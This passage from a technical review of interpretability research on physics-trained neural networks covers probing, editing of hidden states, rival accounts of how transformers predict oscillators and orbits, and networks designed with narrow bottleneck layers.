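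In a separate test, Liu and Chen shifted one disc by 0.05, 0.10 or 0.20 and kept all velocities fixed. All three networks tested passed the basic checks after this edit, but they also passed with no edit and with a random edit. The check against editing the wrong disc failed in all three. Much of this is again explained by tolerance, because the limits for cases without collisions allow a position to be off by 0.22 to 0.27, more than the largest shift. The test therefore could not have shown that the networks use position, and Liu and Chen rightly do not take the failure as evidence that they don't.

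### Directions that move with the trajectory

An edit that is correct at one moment may be in the wrong direction a moment later. If an edit raises the velocity of the mass on a spring by 1, then after a time t the velocity is higher by cos t and the position by sin t. After a quarter of a cycle, the whole difference is in the position.

In *Compact but Moving*, Chen and Liu (2026) tracked the effect of their velocity edit on the hidden state of the same disc network. At each step, they subtracted the unedited run's hidden state from the edited run's and measured the fraction of the difference's squared length that lay within the original four directions. One step after the edit, that fraction was only 0.8% to 13.7%.

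The network's design largely explains why. A new observation reaches the hidden state through only 16 numbers per disc, or 32 of its 192 numbers. The other 160 depend on earlier steps, which are identical with and without the velocity change. The differences from which Liu and Chen derived their four directions therefore lie within those 32 numbers, and reducing 32 numbers to four directions is less striking than reducing 192. On the next step, without a new observation, the network recomputes the 32 numbers from the other 160, so the effect of the edit has to move elsewhere. This also fits the reuse of the four directions at steps 5 to 9, because the network had just received an observation in each of those tests.

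Chen and Liu could predict where the difference went. At every step of the unedited run, they computed how strongly each hidden number at the next step responds to a tiny change in each current one, which gives a 192 by 192 table of slopes. They then carried the four starting directions forward by multiplying them by each step's table in turn. The resulting directions contained 87% to 97% of the difference after one step and 88% to 98% after twelve.

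To test whether the carried difference still had its effect, they added the predicted difference to the unedited hidden state at a later step and let the network continue. On a scale where 0 is no better than the unedited run and 1 is as good as the original edit, the median result was between 0.74 and 1.03 in nine networks. A tenth network was excluded because it had failed a basic test of prediction. Two of the nine did not meet all the criteria, which included the controls.

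Chen and Liu found the same pattern in an LSTM, a more standard recurrent design in which an observation can alter all 384 hidden numbers. Four directions were not enough, but six were. The LSTM test is easier in one respect, because they took the starting edit from the network's own response to the altered observation instead of computing it from the requested change.

The slopes describe small changes much better than large ones. For pushes a tenth as large as the edit, ranking 52 directions by slope matched the ranking of their actual effects almost perfectly. For the full edit, using the slopes at the unedited state to predict the change in the next eight predicted steps gave a median error of 19% to 116% of the change's size, depending on the network and the group of cases. A researcher who wants to edit a quantity repeatedly during a rollout should therefore refit the direction at each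 step, or carry it forward as Chen and Liu did, rather than reuse one fixed direction.

### Holding a pendulum's energy constant

Bao repeatedly edited a conserved quantity along its gradient during a rollout of DreamerV3, a published world model (a network that learns to predict future observations) with 13.5 million weights. Bao trained three copies on 204 silent clips of a frictionless pendulum at 64 by 64 pixels, without labels for angle, velocity or energy, and set aside 52 clips for analysis.

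The search for an invariant also used no labels. Bao reduced the hidden state to its 12 main directions of variation and listed every product of up to four of these numbers, 1,819 terms in all. A candidate invariant C is a weighted sum of these terms, scored by

ratio(C) = (average variance of C within a clip) / (total variance of C).

A ratio near 0 means that C stays constant during each clip but differs between clips. A standard matrix calculation finds the weights that give the lowest ratio. Any function of a conserved quantity, such as E², is conserved too, so Bao used a further criterion to choose among the best candidates. This criterion favours a C whose gradient fits the way the network updates its hidden state, as the gradient of the energy fits the motion of a real pendulum.

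In the trained networks, the resulting C correlated with the true energy at 0.967 to 0.975. The best of the six untrained copies reached 0.908, and four were above 0.7, the threshold Bao had used for earlier, smaller models. The trained networks agreed with one another far more closely than the untrained ones did.

For the three networks trained on a damped pendulum, Bao chose the friction level from simulator data before training, so that the pendulum lost 17% of its energy per swing cycle. Very strong friction would have stopped all the pendulums and left many numbers constant for a trivial reason. On held-out data, the best candidates had ratios of 0.983 to 0.994 with friction and 0.003 to 0.012 without it. The search therefore does not find an invariant where the physics has none. It cannot show whether the friction networks encode energy, because it looks only for constants and a damped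 pendulum's energy is not constant.

When the frictionless networks predicted 50 frames ahead without input, C drifted. After each predicted step, Bao moved the 12 numbers z partway back to the starting value C₀:

z ← z − α·(C(z) − C₀)·∇C / |∇C|²,

where ∇C is the gradient of C and α sets the strength. Suppose a mass on a spring started with an energy of 0.5 and a rollout has let it drift to x = 1.1, v = 0, where the energy is 0.605. With α = 0.4, the strongest setting Bao used, the formula moves x to 1.062 and the energy to 0.564, which removes about 40% of the excess.

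At that strength, the error in the predicted frames fell by 2.9%, 3.3% and 3.5% in the three networks. Bao also ran the correction with 20 random polynomials in each network, and the median error rose by 53.9%. Correcting the friction networks with their own best candidates changed the error by 0.5%.

The gain shows that the drift in C contributes to the prediction error, but not that the network uses energy to predict. A gradient edit also changes the angle and velocity that the hidden state encodes, so a network that computes everything from those two would improve too. The correction also leaves timing errors, because a pendulum with the right energy can still be at the wrong point of its swing. This may be one reason the gain is so small. Bao fitted C on the same 52 clips used to measure the error, so the gain on new clips could be even smaller.

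The random polynomials are a weak control. Almost any function of a real pendulum's state changes as it swings, so holding a random one near its starting value interferes with correct motion. Bao matched the polynomials in norm, but this does not make the random corrections as small as the real ones, because multiplying C by a constant doesn't change the correction in the formula.

Even with this advantage, the effect was not specific to the recovered invariant in one of the three networks. There, 7 of the 20 random constraints lowered the error, the best by 21.9%, compared with 2.9% for the invariant. Three of the 20 also beat the invariant when Bao compared the trend over all strengths. In the other two networks, no random constraint lowered the error at the strongest setting. Bao doesn't know why the one network differs. Its rollouts may have a larger fault, unrelated to energy, that a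 random constraint happens to reduce.

A better control would pull C towards the starting value of a different clip. The corrections would then be smooth and follow the same gradient, and the simulator could compute how a pendulum with that clip's energy should swing.

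## Comparing rival accounts of the calculation

Bao's energy correction would help a network that uses energy, but it would also help one that works only with angle and velocity. More generally, several methods can give the same prediction through different intermediate quantities, so testing a single quantity gives little evidence about which method a network uses. It helps to write down the rival methods first and then look for tests where they predict different results.

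### Two routes to the same number

Suppose a network sees one example of a proportional relationship, x₁ = 2 and y₁ = 6, and has to predict y₂ for x₂ = 5. It can compute either

y₂ = (y₁/x₁)·x₂ = 3·5 = 15 or y₂ = (x₂/x₁)·y₁ = 2.5·6 = 15.

Only the first route computes the slope, here w = 3, as with the constant k in the pendulum's small swings. The formulas agree for every input, so testing the network's outputs cannot show which one it uses, but editing its internal values can. If the network uses the slope, changing it from 3 to 4 should give an output of 20. If it uses the ratio of the x values, changing that from 2.5 to 3 should give 18.

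The choice remains when the network sees many examples. The best-fitting slope is then Σxᵢyᵢ/Σxᵢ², and the prediction for a new x is

(Σxᵢyᵢ/Σxᵢ²)·x = Σcᵢyᵢ, where cᵢ = x·xᵢ/Σxⱼ².

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the earlier y values. Attention, which a transformer uses to combine information from earlier points, also computes weighted sums, with weights that depend on how the current input compares with each earlier one. A transformer could therefore easily compute the right-hand side without computing the slope.

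### Four criteria from a straight-line task

Kantamneni and colleagues used this straight-line task to develop criteria for deciding whether a transformer uses a particular method. They trained 25 small transformers, with one to five layers and hidden states of 2 to 32 numbers. Each of the 5,000 training series had its own slope between −0.75 and 0.75.

A network might store the slope as w² or some other function of w, so the team designed what they call a Taylor probe. It looks for coefficients a₁ to aₙ and a weighted sum of activations u·h such that

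a₁w + a₂w² + … + aₙwⁿ ≈ u·h.

A Taylor probe uses canonical correlation analysis to find the weighted sum of activations and the weighted sum of powers of a quantity that correlate most strongly. Unlike a polynomial probe, it doesn't multiply activations together, so it cannot compute a spring's energy from a layer that holds only position and velocity. On symmetric data it fails there just as a linear probe does. A Taylor probe can also score highly by finding w², which doesn't give the sign of the slope w. In these networks, powers above the second added nothing. The larger networks mostly stored w linearly, and many of the smallest did not store it at all.

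A reverse probe is the backwards regression that gave the edit directions earlier. Here it predicts the hidden state from w and w². The team used it to edit the slope and to measure how much of the hidden state's variance the slope explains.

The four criteria for a method with a given intermediate quantity are:

1. The hidden state encodes the quantity.
2. Networks that encode it better also predict better.
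3. The quantity explains almost all the variance of some hidden state.
4. Changing the quantity in the hidden state changes the output as the method requires.

Kantamneni and colleagues call the first two correlational, the third weak causal evidence and the fourth strong causal evidence. But the third involves no intervention, so even "weak causal evidence" overstates it. They also state the last two as "if and only if" conditions, which is too strong. A network can use a quantity that takes up little of its hidden state, and an edit can fail because it misses a second copy of the quantity or succeed through a pathway that is inactive on real inputs.

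For the fourth criterion, they used the reverse probe to set the slope to 0.5 in every series, then divided the predicted y by x to find the slope the network had applied. The edit worked fully in 4 of the 25 networks, partly in 5 and not at all in 16. In two of the partial cases, the outputs had slopes of both 0.5 and −0.5. This fits a network that stores w², which is 0.25 for both, and presumably gets the sign from elsewhere. The 16 failures are harder to interpret because some of those networks may have used the other route, but the edit could also have missed the slope that a network did use.

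### Three ways to move a spring forward

The main study concerns a mass on a spring with possible friction, the harmonic oscillator, whose position x obeys

d²x/dt² + 2γ·dx/dt + ω₀²x = 0.

Here ω₀ sets how fast the mass oscillates and γ sets how quickly friction stops it. If s is the pair (x, v), the equation becomes ds/dt = As, where A is the 2×2 matrix with rows (0, 1) and (−ω₀², −2γ). The transformers received up to 65 successive values of s and predicted the next one. They received neither ω₀ nor the time step Δt, so they had to infer what they needed from the earlier values.

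Kantamneni and colleagues listed three candidate methods:

| Method | Next state | Intermediate quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Linear multistep | Σαⱼsₙ₋ⱼ + Σβⱼ(AΔt)sₙ₋ⱼ, with fixed α and β | AΔt |
| Taylor expansion | sₙ + (AΔt)sₙ + (AΔt)²sₙ/2 + …, cut off at some power | (AΔt)ʲ |
| Matrix exponential | e^(AΔt)·sₙ | e^(AΔt) |

The matrix exponential is the infinite Taylor expansion, and it is exact. Without friction, its rows are (cos θ, sin θ/ω₀) and (−ω₀·sin θ, cos θ), where θ = ω₀Δt. To test for the Taylor expansion, the team probed for the third power because the first power is also the multistep method's intermediate.

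The table gives the results without friction, followed by those with friction in brackets.

| Criterion | Multistep | Taylor | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. R² of the best probe | 0.66 (0.51) | 0.67 (0.25) | 0.84 (0.54) |
| 2. Correlation of encoding with performance | 0.73 (0.44) | 0.74 (0.39) | 0.89 (0.44) |
| 3. Variance of hidden state explained | 0.42 (0.15) | 0.53 (0.11) | 0.78 (0.16) |
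| 4. Share of edited networks that beat guessing | 0.44 (none given) | 0.44 (none given) | 0.72 (none given) |

The matrix exponential scored highest on every criterion in the frictionless case. The last row comes from an edit that replaced the real hidden state with the one the reverse probe predicted from each intermediate. After this edit, 18 of 25 networks predicted better than a guess of the average with the exponential, compared with 11 of 25 for each rival. That baseline is easy to beat, but the exponential's errors were also about a tenth the size of its rivals' errors.

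In the second, more demanding kind of edit, the researchers changed Δt or ω₀, recalculated each intermediate, and inserted the corresponding hidden state. They then checked whether the network predicted as if the spring or the time step had changed. They report this test for two networks, one of them chosen because the rival intermediates explained its hidden states best. The exponential worked best in both. The journal version, *How Do Transformers Model Physics?* (Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark, 2024), adds that the exponential suits this task because it works for any time step, while the other two need short ones.

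Part of the exponential's lead may come from how the comparison was set up. Without friction, its matrix has three different varying entries and each rival's has only two, so a reverse probe has more values to use. The entries of (AΔt)³ also reach several hundred, so a few extreme cases dominate a linear fit. A Taylor probe could have allowed for this, but the team tested only linear encodings for the oscillator.

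### Testing for by-products

The other two intermediates were also decodable, with an R² of about two thirds. To test whether this supported the rival methods, Kantamneni and colleagues built synthetic hidden states from the matrix exponential alone and applied the same probes. The rival methods' scores on criteria 1 and 3 were close to those from the real networks. Their intermediates could therefore be by-products, decodable only because they are related to the exponential.

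A simplified case shows why. Fix ω₀ at 1 and let θ vary evenly from 0 to 2π. A hidden state built from the exponential then contains only cos θ and sin θ, while the entries of AΔt are θ and −θ. The covariance of θ with sin θ is −1, the variance of sin θ is ½, and that of θ is π²/3. Since cos θ doesn't help, the best linear probe for θ has

R² = (−1)² / (½ · π²/3) = 6/π² ≈ 0.61.

The corresponding figure for θ³ is 0.60. A network that never computes AΔt or its cube would therefore score almost as well as the trained networks, which scored 0.66 and 0.67. This comparison is rough because ω₀ also varied in the real data.

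The published test runs in only one direction. Building hidden states from AΔt alone and probing them for the exponential would show whether the reverse explanation also fits. If those probes matched the exponential's score of 0.84, the probe scores would not distinguish the two methods.

*Represented Is Not Computed* (Darade and Thorat, 2026), a later study of arithmetic, found by-products in transformers trained to output a chosen digit of a number N written in base B. The digit at position D is exactly the remainder when N/B^D, rounded down, is divided by B. Where D appears in the input, linear probes recovered B^D with an R² of 1.00 and N/B^D with an R² of 0.96. Some of these quantities were nearly as decodable before training.

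Darade and Thorat then replaced what the answer positions read from that place with values from a donor input. When the donor differed only in N or only in B, the answer never changed. When it differed only in D, the network gave the donor's answer 99.84% of the time. If the answer positions had read N/B^D there, donors with a different N or B would have changed the answer too. Darade and Thorat leave open whether the network computes the formula later, at the answer positions.

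### A method missing from the list

With friction, all the scores fell. The three intermediates together explained less than a quarter of the hidden state's variance. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that friction makes the motion die away, so a less precise method is enough. They also suggest that the transformers may use a method not on the list.

One such method needs no velocity at all. For a frictionless spring,

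xₙ₊₁ = 2cos(ω₀Δt)·xₙ − xₙ₋₁

holds exactly, and friction changes only the two coefficients. Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues (2025), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems*, studied when a transformer can represent this recurrence. They reduced the network to a single attention head with no direct path from input to output, so it could only take a weighted average of the last two positions and multiply it by a constant. Since the weights are positive, both coefficients must have the same sign. The network reproduced a stiff spring whose coefficients were −0.44 and −0.98, but failed on a softer one that needed a positive and a negative coefficient. A second head solved the problem. An architecture can therefore exclude a method before anyone fits a probe. The oscillator networks of Kantamneni and colleagues also had one head per layer, but they had up to five layers,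 so the recurrence is not excluded there.

Probing would struggle to detect it, because 2cos(ω₀Δt) is the sum of two entries of the matrix exponential. A network that used the recurrence would score well on part of the exponential. Tests on the network's output can separate the methods better. Take a spring with ω₀ = 1 at xₙ = 1 and vₙ = 0, and compare the next position that each method predicts for a short step, for a step of half a cycle, and for a short step after someone has changed the last velocity in the input from 0 to 1:

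| Method | Δt = 0.5 | Δt = π | Δt = 0.5, last velocity changed to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix exponential | 0.878 | −1 | 1.357 |
| Taylor expansion to the third power | 0.875 | −3.93 | 1.354 |
| A two-step multistep rule (Adams–Bashforth) | 0.880 | 1 | 1.630 |
| Recurrence on positions | 0.878 | −1 | 0.878 |

The four methods agree to within 0.005 on the ordinary short step. The long step rules out the Taylor and multistep rules for any network that predicts it accurately, and the training data included steps up to a full cycle. The changed velocity then distinguishes the exponential from the recurrence. The change should come at the end of a long history, so that it hardly affects the network's estimate of ω₀ and Δt. Kantamneni and colleagues did not rule out the recurrence or a mixture of methods, and they acknowledge that the network may combine the exponential with other methods.

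### Several accounts can pass the same edits

Even perfect results on edits may not identify a single method. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. The task was XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can compute it as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

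Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms against a trained network with two hidden layers of three units each. They tried every way of assigning the algorithms' intermediate steps to groups of units and scored each assignment by interchanges. Both algorithms had assignments that scored perfectly, 159 in total. As the hidden layers grew from two to five units, the median number of perfect assignments rose from 8 to 3,700, and fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one.

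An algorithm can match a network on XOR fairly easily, because the inputs are noisy copies of only four combinations. A physical quantity can take any value in a range, and an account must also match the size of each effect, so fewer wrong accounts should pass. Training the networks on several tasks at once also reduced the number of accounts, up to about four tasks. But passing an edit test still supports a proposed method only over the rivals that failed the same test.

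### Ellipses or forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu and colleagues compared two accounts of how a transformer predicts a planet's orbit. In the Newtonian account, the network computes the star's pull at the current position and uses it to step forward. In the Keplerian account, it fits an ellipse to all the positions so far and continues along the curve.

The study began as an attempt to explain why Vafa and colleagues' orbit model had failed the force test they gave it. That model had to learn which of its 7,000 coordinate bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues found that a linear probe recovered the coordinates from its bin representations with an R² of only about 0.86, so points on a circle came out as a scattered cloud. They gave their own transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added random noise to the inputs during training to keep small errors from building up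 over a rollout.

The training orbits had eccentricities from 0 to 0.8, with 100 positions each, spaced 0.2 time units apart. The researchers varied the context, which is the number of past positions the network could see. They fitted linear probes for the force and for the shape of the ellipse, described by its two half-diameters and the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector, which points from the star to the orbit's closest point. They report the best score over all layers.

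| Context | R² for force | R² for ellipse parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Contexts of intermediate length gave intermediate scores. The networks with long contexts also predicted more accurately, which Liu and colleagues explain by saying that a fitted curve is less affected by noise.

Training clearly led to different hidden states. The probe missed about a hundred times less of the force's variance with two positions than with a hundred. The conference version goes further, describing the long-context network as "fitting elliptical parameters instead of computing gravitational forces". The probes can't show this, because Liu and colleagues edited no hidden state. They also give no untrained baseline for the force probes.

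The baseline matters because force is a function of the network's input. With the star at the origin and GM = 1, a planet of unit mass at position r feels the force F = −r/|r|³. The network receives r directly, so random nonlinear units might already make some of F decodable. There is a second reason to expect a high score. Over a short step, the laws of motion give approximately

rₙ₊₁ = 2rₙ − rₙ₋₁ + Δt²·F, and so F = (rₙ₊₁ − 2rₙ + rₙ₋₁)/Δt².

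Each component of the force is therefore approximately a weighted sum of three positions. A linear probe can compute it from any layer that contains an accurate prediction and the last two positions, however the network made the prediction.

The ellipse parameters have the same problem. Two positions a known time apart fix the orbit, so a network with a context of two could use the Keplerian method. A network that sees a hundred positions could also use the Newtonian method by ignoring all but the last two. The short context makes a force-like calculation more likely, because the network has few points to fit a curve to, but doesn't prove that one takes place.

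Editing the stored variables could distinguish the accounts. Suppose a planet is on a circular orbit of radius 1. Doubling the stored force corresponds to doubling the star's mass, so a simulator can compute the correct next position, which is about Δt²·F = 0.04 closer to the star. For a network that uses the ellipse, the researcher would instead change the stored half-length of the orbit from 1 to 1.2, adjusting the other parameters to match and keeping the planet's position and direction of motion the same. The planet's speed then rises from 1 to 1.08, and the predicted position should move about 0.016 further along its path. Running both edits on both networks would test the claim that context length determines which method a network uses.

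### A procedure for comparing accounts

1. **List the rivals.** Write each method as a formula, with the intermediate quantities it needs. Include methods that use only the raw history, such as the recurrence, and cross out those that the architecture or the context cannot support. In a second experiment, Duthé and colleagues gave a network the past positions of one of two coupled masses, a system with four state variables. Three past positions were too few to predict the motion, and four were enough.
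2. **Find what tells them apart.** Look first for inputs on which the methods give different outputs, such as long time steps or a sudden change in velocity, because this test needs no access to the hidden state. If the formulas always agree, as the two routes to y₂ do, find a quantity that only one of them computes.
3. **Test for by-products.** Build synthetic hidden states from each method's intermediates in turn, run all the probes on them, and compare the scores with the real network's. Adding noise until the first method's own score matches the real one makes the comparison fairer. Probe an untrained network as well.
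4. **Edit the quantities that differ.** Calculate beforehand what each method predicts for each edit, and edit the rivals' quantities as well as the favourite's. A high probe score is no substitute. In one of Modgil's fluid models, a direction that read the shape of the flow's spectrum almost perfectly had no effect when Modgil pushed the hidden state along it.
5. **Report every method that remains.** For the frictionless oscillator, that means the matrix exponential and, until someone runs the velocity test, the recurrence on positions.

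## Building networks that must pass through a few variables

In an ordinary network, many activations could carry the calculation, so researchers have to guess which methods to look for. They can instead design the network so that its prediction has to go through a few numbers, such as a layer of two units. Because the prediction then depends only on those numbers, a second copy of the information elsewhere in the network can't undo an edit to them. The numbers may still not match the variables a physicist would choose.

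### A narrow layer between observation and answer

In *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (2018), Iten, Metger and colleagues built SciNet, an early network of this kind. An encoder compresses observations into a few numbers. A decoder receives only those numbers and a question, such as where an object will be at a given time, and outputs the answer.

In their first example, the encoder received 50 positions of a damped pendulum, which they simulated as a mass on a spring with friction. The stiffness and damping differed between examples, and the middle layer had three units. After training, one unit rose almost linearly with the damping, another rose almost linearly with the stiffness, and the third stayed nearly constant. The prediction error was less than 2% of the amplitude. An edit to such a network would be easy to check by measuring the predicted period. With a mass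 of 1 kg and a damping of 0.5 kg/s, changing the stiffness unit from its value for 5 kg/s² to its value for 10 kg/s² should shorten the period from 2.83 to 1.99 seconds.

Training helped to separate stiffness and damping by penalising information in the middle layer and encouraging its units to vary independently. It also helped that stiffness and damping were independent in the data, and Iten and colleagues say that their method relies on such uncorrelated sampling.

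They next simulated a free particle hitting a mass on a rotating rod. The question included the free particle's path after the collision, and the answer was the rod's later position. The middle layer had a single unit, which stored the total angular momentum. With both masses and the rod length equal to 1, this is J = ω − v, where ω is the rod's angular velocity and v is the particle's sideways velocity. A rod turning at 2 with v = 0.5 has J = 1.5, and so does a rod turning at 1 with v = −0.5. If the particle leaves with v = −0.5, the rod turns at 1 afterwards in both cases. The network can answer accurately from a single smooth unit only if that unit stores J or a function of it, so the discovery depended heavily on the researchers' choice of question and layer width.

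The third example shows how a restriction on the dynamics can select coordinates. The encoder received the angles of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth, and SciNet could only move its two internal numbers forward in time by adding a constant to each. Seen from Earth, Mars sometimes reverses its direction, so its angle doesn't change by a fixed amount each week. Seen from the Sun, on the simulated circular orbits, Earth advances 6.9 degrees a week and Mars 3.7. SciNet stored weighted sums of these two angles. Storing each angle separately would not have met the restriction any better, since their sum also advances steadily, by 10.6 degrees a week. Real orbits are slightly elliptical, so even the angles seen from the Sun would not meet the restriction exactly.

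### Messages that turned out to be forces

In a graph network that simulates particles, each particle sends every other particle a list of numbers, called a message. The network adds up the messages each particle receives and computes the particle's acceleration from the total. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, noticed that Newtonian mechanics has the same structure, with forces in place of messages.

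They also gave an argument for why the messages should become forces. Suppose the function a turns a total message into an acceleration and is correct for any number of particles. For two senders with messages e₁ and e₂, the accelerations must add up:

a(e₁ + e₂) = a(e₁) + a(e₂).

For a given receiving particle, the function *a* must therefore be linear. If the message has as many numbers as the force has components, *a* is invertible, and each message is a linear transformation of the force.

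To test this, they trained networks with 100-component messages, networks whose messages had one component per spatial dimension, and networks with 100-component messages and an L1 penalty, which pushes unneeded components towards zero. They then measured how much of the variance in the most active components the true force explained.

| Simulation | 100 numbers | Narrow message | 100 numbers with penalty |
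|---|---|---|---|
| Springs, 2D | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Gravity, 2D | 0.004 | 0.993 | 0.990 |
| Gravity, 3D | 0.002 | 0.994 | 0.977 |
| Electric charges, 2D | 0.016 | 0.947 | 0.004 |
| Electric charges, 3D | 0.013 | 0.980 | 0.002 |

Wide messages may still contain the force despite their low scores in the first column, because reverse R² is also low when a message carries a lot of other variation. The charge results are more of a problem, because the penalised networks predicted charged particles about as accurately as the narrow ones, but their main message components were unrelated to the force. A penalty that encourages compact messages therefore doesn't guarantee that they represent physical variables.

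Symbolic regression on the messages recovered several of the force laws. For gravity in three dimensions, one message component of a narrow network followed (0.021·Δx·m₂ − 0.077·Δy·m₂)/r³, where m₂ is the sender's mass. The formula doesn't include the receiver's mass, so the message gives the acceleration the sender causes, which is the force divided by the receiver's mass. The network predicts accelerations, so it doesn't need the force itself.

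Cranmer and colleagues also applied the method to a problem with no known law: predicting how much matter surrounds a clump of dark matter in a simulated universe. The extracted formula had an error of 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by hand. When they trained without the densest fifth of the clumps, the graph network's error rose from 0.063 on the training data to 0.142 on the excluded clumps, while the formula's error rose only from 0.081 to 0.089.

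*Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022) trained a graph network on 30 years of trajectories of the Sun, planets and large moons, and also learned the masses. Symbolic regression on the network's force component gave Newton's law of gravitation. The review *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) describes this as an improved version of Cranmer and colleagues' framework. The data can't determine the masses and the gravitational constant separately, because doubling every mass and halving the constant leaves all the orbits unchanged.

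### A learned energy function

Hamiltonian networks also pass the whole prediction through one number, the energy-like H. For positions q and momenta p, the motion is

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q.

Training compares these slopes with the true rates of change. The resulting motion conserves H whatever function the network has learned, because

dH/dt = (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q) = 0.

Greydanus and colleagues describe H as analogous to total energy, and it matches the true energy only to the extent that training succeeds. *Learning Neural Hamiltonian Dynamics* (2022) traces the idea of learning such dynamics back to the 1990s. Cranmer and colleagues split H into a term for each particle and a term for each pair. For charged particles, they recovered a pair energy of 0.0019·q₁q₂/r, which has the correct form. They had to penalise the pair term during training because it can absorb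 part of the single-particle energies without changing the total.

Later designs built the same structure into the time step. *Machine Learning of Nonlinear Waves* (2025) describes SympNets, whose layers are all symplectic. For a single pendulum, each layer therefore preserves areas in the plane of angle and momentum, as the true motion does. SympNets can provably approximate any smooth symplectic map.

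### Stable rollouts and correct counterfactuals need different constraints

In *Conservation Buys Stability and Factoring Buys Counterfactuals in Physical World Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of such constraints. They trained networks to predict one step of the motion of three bodies attracting one another, then ran them for 2,000 steps, a hundred times the training horizon. In a second test, they reversed the sign of the gravitational constant G, so that the bodies repelled one another, which never happened in training.

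Some of the models had a learned energy function and a symplectic step. Others had a "factored" coupling, where the network learns an interaction U and the force is −G times the slope of U. In the table, energy drift is the error in the true energy divided by its starting value. The error under reversed gravity is the squared error of the trajectory divided by the variance of the true trajectory.

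| Model | Energy drift after 2,000 steps | Follows reversed gravity? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither constraint | Over 10,000 | No |
| Energy function only | 3.9 | No |
| Factored coupling only | Over 10,000 | Yes, with an error of 0.35 |
| Both | 1.7 | Yes, with an error of 0.08 |

The two constraints have separate effects here, but "stable" means only that the error stays bounded. A drift of 1.7 is a 170% error in the energy. In a related comparison, the model with only an energy function had a drift of 0.40 after 100 steps, while an unconstrained network that learns rates of change had a drift of 0.08. By step 1,000, the unconstrained network's drift had passed 10,000. The symplectic step nearly conserves a quantity close to the learned energy, but the learned energy can itself be wrong.

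The correct response to reversed gravity comes partly from algebra, because a force proportional to G must change sign when G does. The network only had to learn how the force depends on the bodies' positions. If the researcher builds in the wrong dependence on G, the model can fail without warning. Wang and colleagues trained a model with a linear coupling on a law in which the force depends on G². It fitted the training range about as well as the correct design (an error of 0.014 against 0.010), but wrongly predicted that the force reverses when G does (0.343 against 0.022). A single test at G = −1 distinguished the candidates, which further tests with positive G could not do.

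For models without the factored coupling, increasing the training data from 32 to 512 attractive trajectories raised the error under reversed gravity from 0.76 to 2.67. Training an unconstrained network on both signs of G fixed the problem with reversed gravity, but its long rollouts still diverged.

### A pendulum's phase space from video

Martini, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2026), in *Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics*, determine the width of the narrow layer from the data. They used 1,200 one-second videos of a real pendulum, reduced to 28 by 28 grey pixels. Their encoder turns a few successive frames into a short list of numbers, and a second network predicts how these numbers change by the next frame. Training rewards mutual information, which measures in bits how much the present numbers reveal about the next ones. In practice, the method learns to pick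 the true next state out of a batch of states. It doesn't have to reconstruct the video, so training doesn't push it to keep details that don't help predict the motion.

The mutual information stopped rising once the layer had two numbers, matching the pendulum's two state variables. It also stopped rising at two input frames, the fewest that can show a velocity. In the plane of the two numbers, the pendulum's angle changed with direction around a central point, and its angular velocity changed with distance from that point. Swings formed closed loops around the resting position, and full rotations circled the central point. Probes recovered the angle accurately after training on 4 to 8 videos, but needed about 256 for the angular velocity.

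Martini and colleagues call the match with the textbook picture unexpected because their objective doesn't favour it, since any smooth, invertible change of the two numbers leaves the mutual information the same. They don't claim that the network learned periods or conserved quantities accurately. For each setting they report the best of ten training runs, chosen by mutual information on the same 200 test videos used for the probe errors, so typical runs may do worse. The pendulum was also an easy case, with clean video and a known answer to check against.

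### Readable, prominent and steerable

Modgil separates decodability from two other properties. A quantity is *prominent* if it dominates the directions that an unsupervised search finds first, so a researcher could find it without labels. It is *steerable* if moving the hidden state along a direction changes that quantity in the network's output without breaking anything else. Modgil's first study found that a network trained to predict fluid flow did no better on decodability or prominence than one trained on false physics.

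In the second study, Modgil tested what makes enstrophy, the total squared spin of the fluid, prominent. The study compared autoencoders, which compress a frame of the flow and redraw it, with and without VICReg, a common training term that makes each number in the hidden state vary and discourages correlations between the numbers. Modgil fixed the rules in advance and tested new models once on 1,005 unseen flows. The prominence score, as in the first study, is a correlation with enstrophy that can reach 1. An untrained network scored 0.380.

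| Autoencoder redraws | Prominence, plain | Prominence, with VICReg | Enstrophy R², plain | Enstrophy R², with VICReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity | 0.860 | 0.522 | 0.862 | 0.933 |
| Vorticity (local spin) | 0.799 | 0.650 | 0.806 | 0.955 |

Redrawing the present frame was enough to make enstrophy prominent, without predicting future frames. VICReg lowered prominence and raised decodability, perhaps because it spreads the information over more directions. Prominence had to drop by at least 0.20 for both types of autoencoder, but it dropped by only 0.149 for vorticity, so the study rated the result "partially supported". The three models from the exploratory stage would have passed on the same data, which shows how much a result can depend on the training run. VICReg also made the redrawn flows about 25 times less accurate, and the study can't separate this effect from the change in the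 hidden state.

Enstrophy's prominence in the hidden state didn't give it control over the output either. In an exploratory test on three models that generate future frames of a flow, Modgil moved the hidden state two standard deviations along the enstrophy direction. The enstrophy of the generated flow changed by only 1% to 5%. In two of the three models, that change was within the range produced by random directions.

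### Building a dial

The third study first tested 84 directions in 21 existing models for steering, and none noticeably affected the drawn flow. Modgil also fitted a direction to predict spectral shape, which describes how the flow's energy divides between large and small eddies. Its predictions correlated with the true shape at 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.96 for an untrained encoder, but moving the hidden state along this direction barely changed the flow. The autoencoders can redraw a flow's spectral shape, so their decoders must get it from something other than this direction. A direction that predicts a variable well is often the wrong one for changing it, so the null result doesn't rule out a better direction in the same hidden state.

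Modgil then designed a network that controls how each property reaches the output. It splits the input between two encoders:

- The first produces a code of eight numbers, the dials, which scale and shift the activations at every stage of the decoder.
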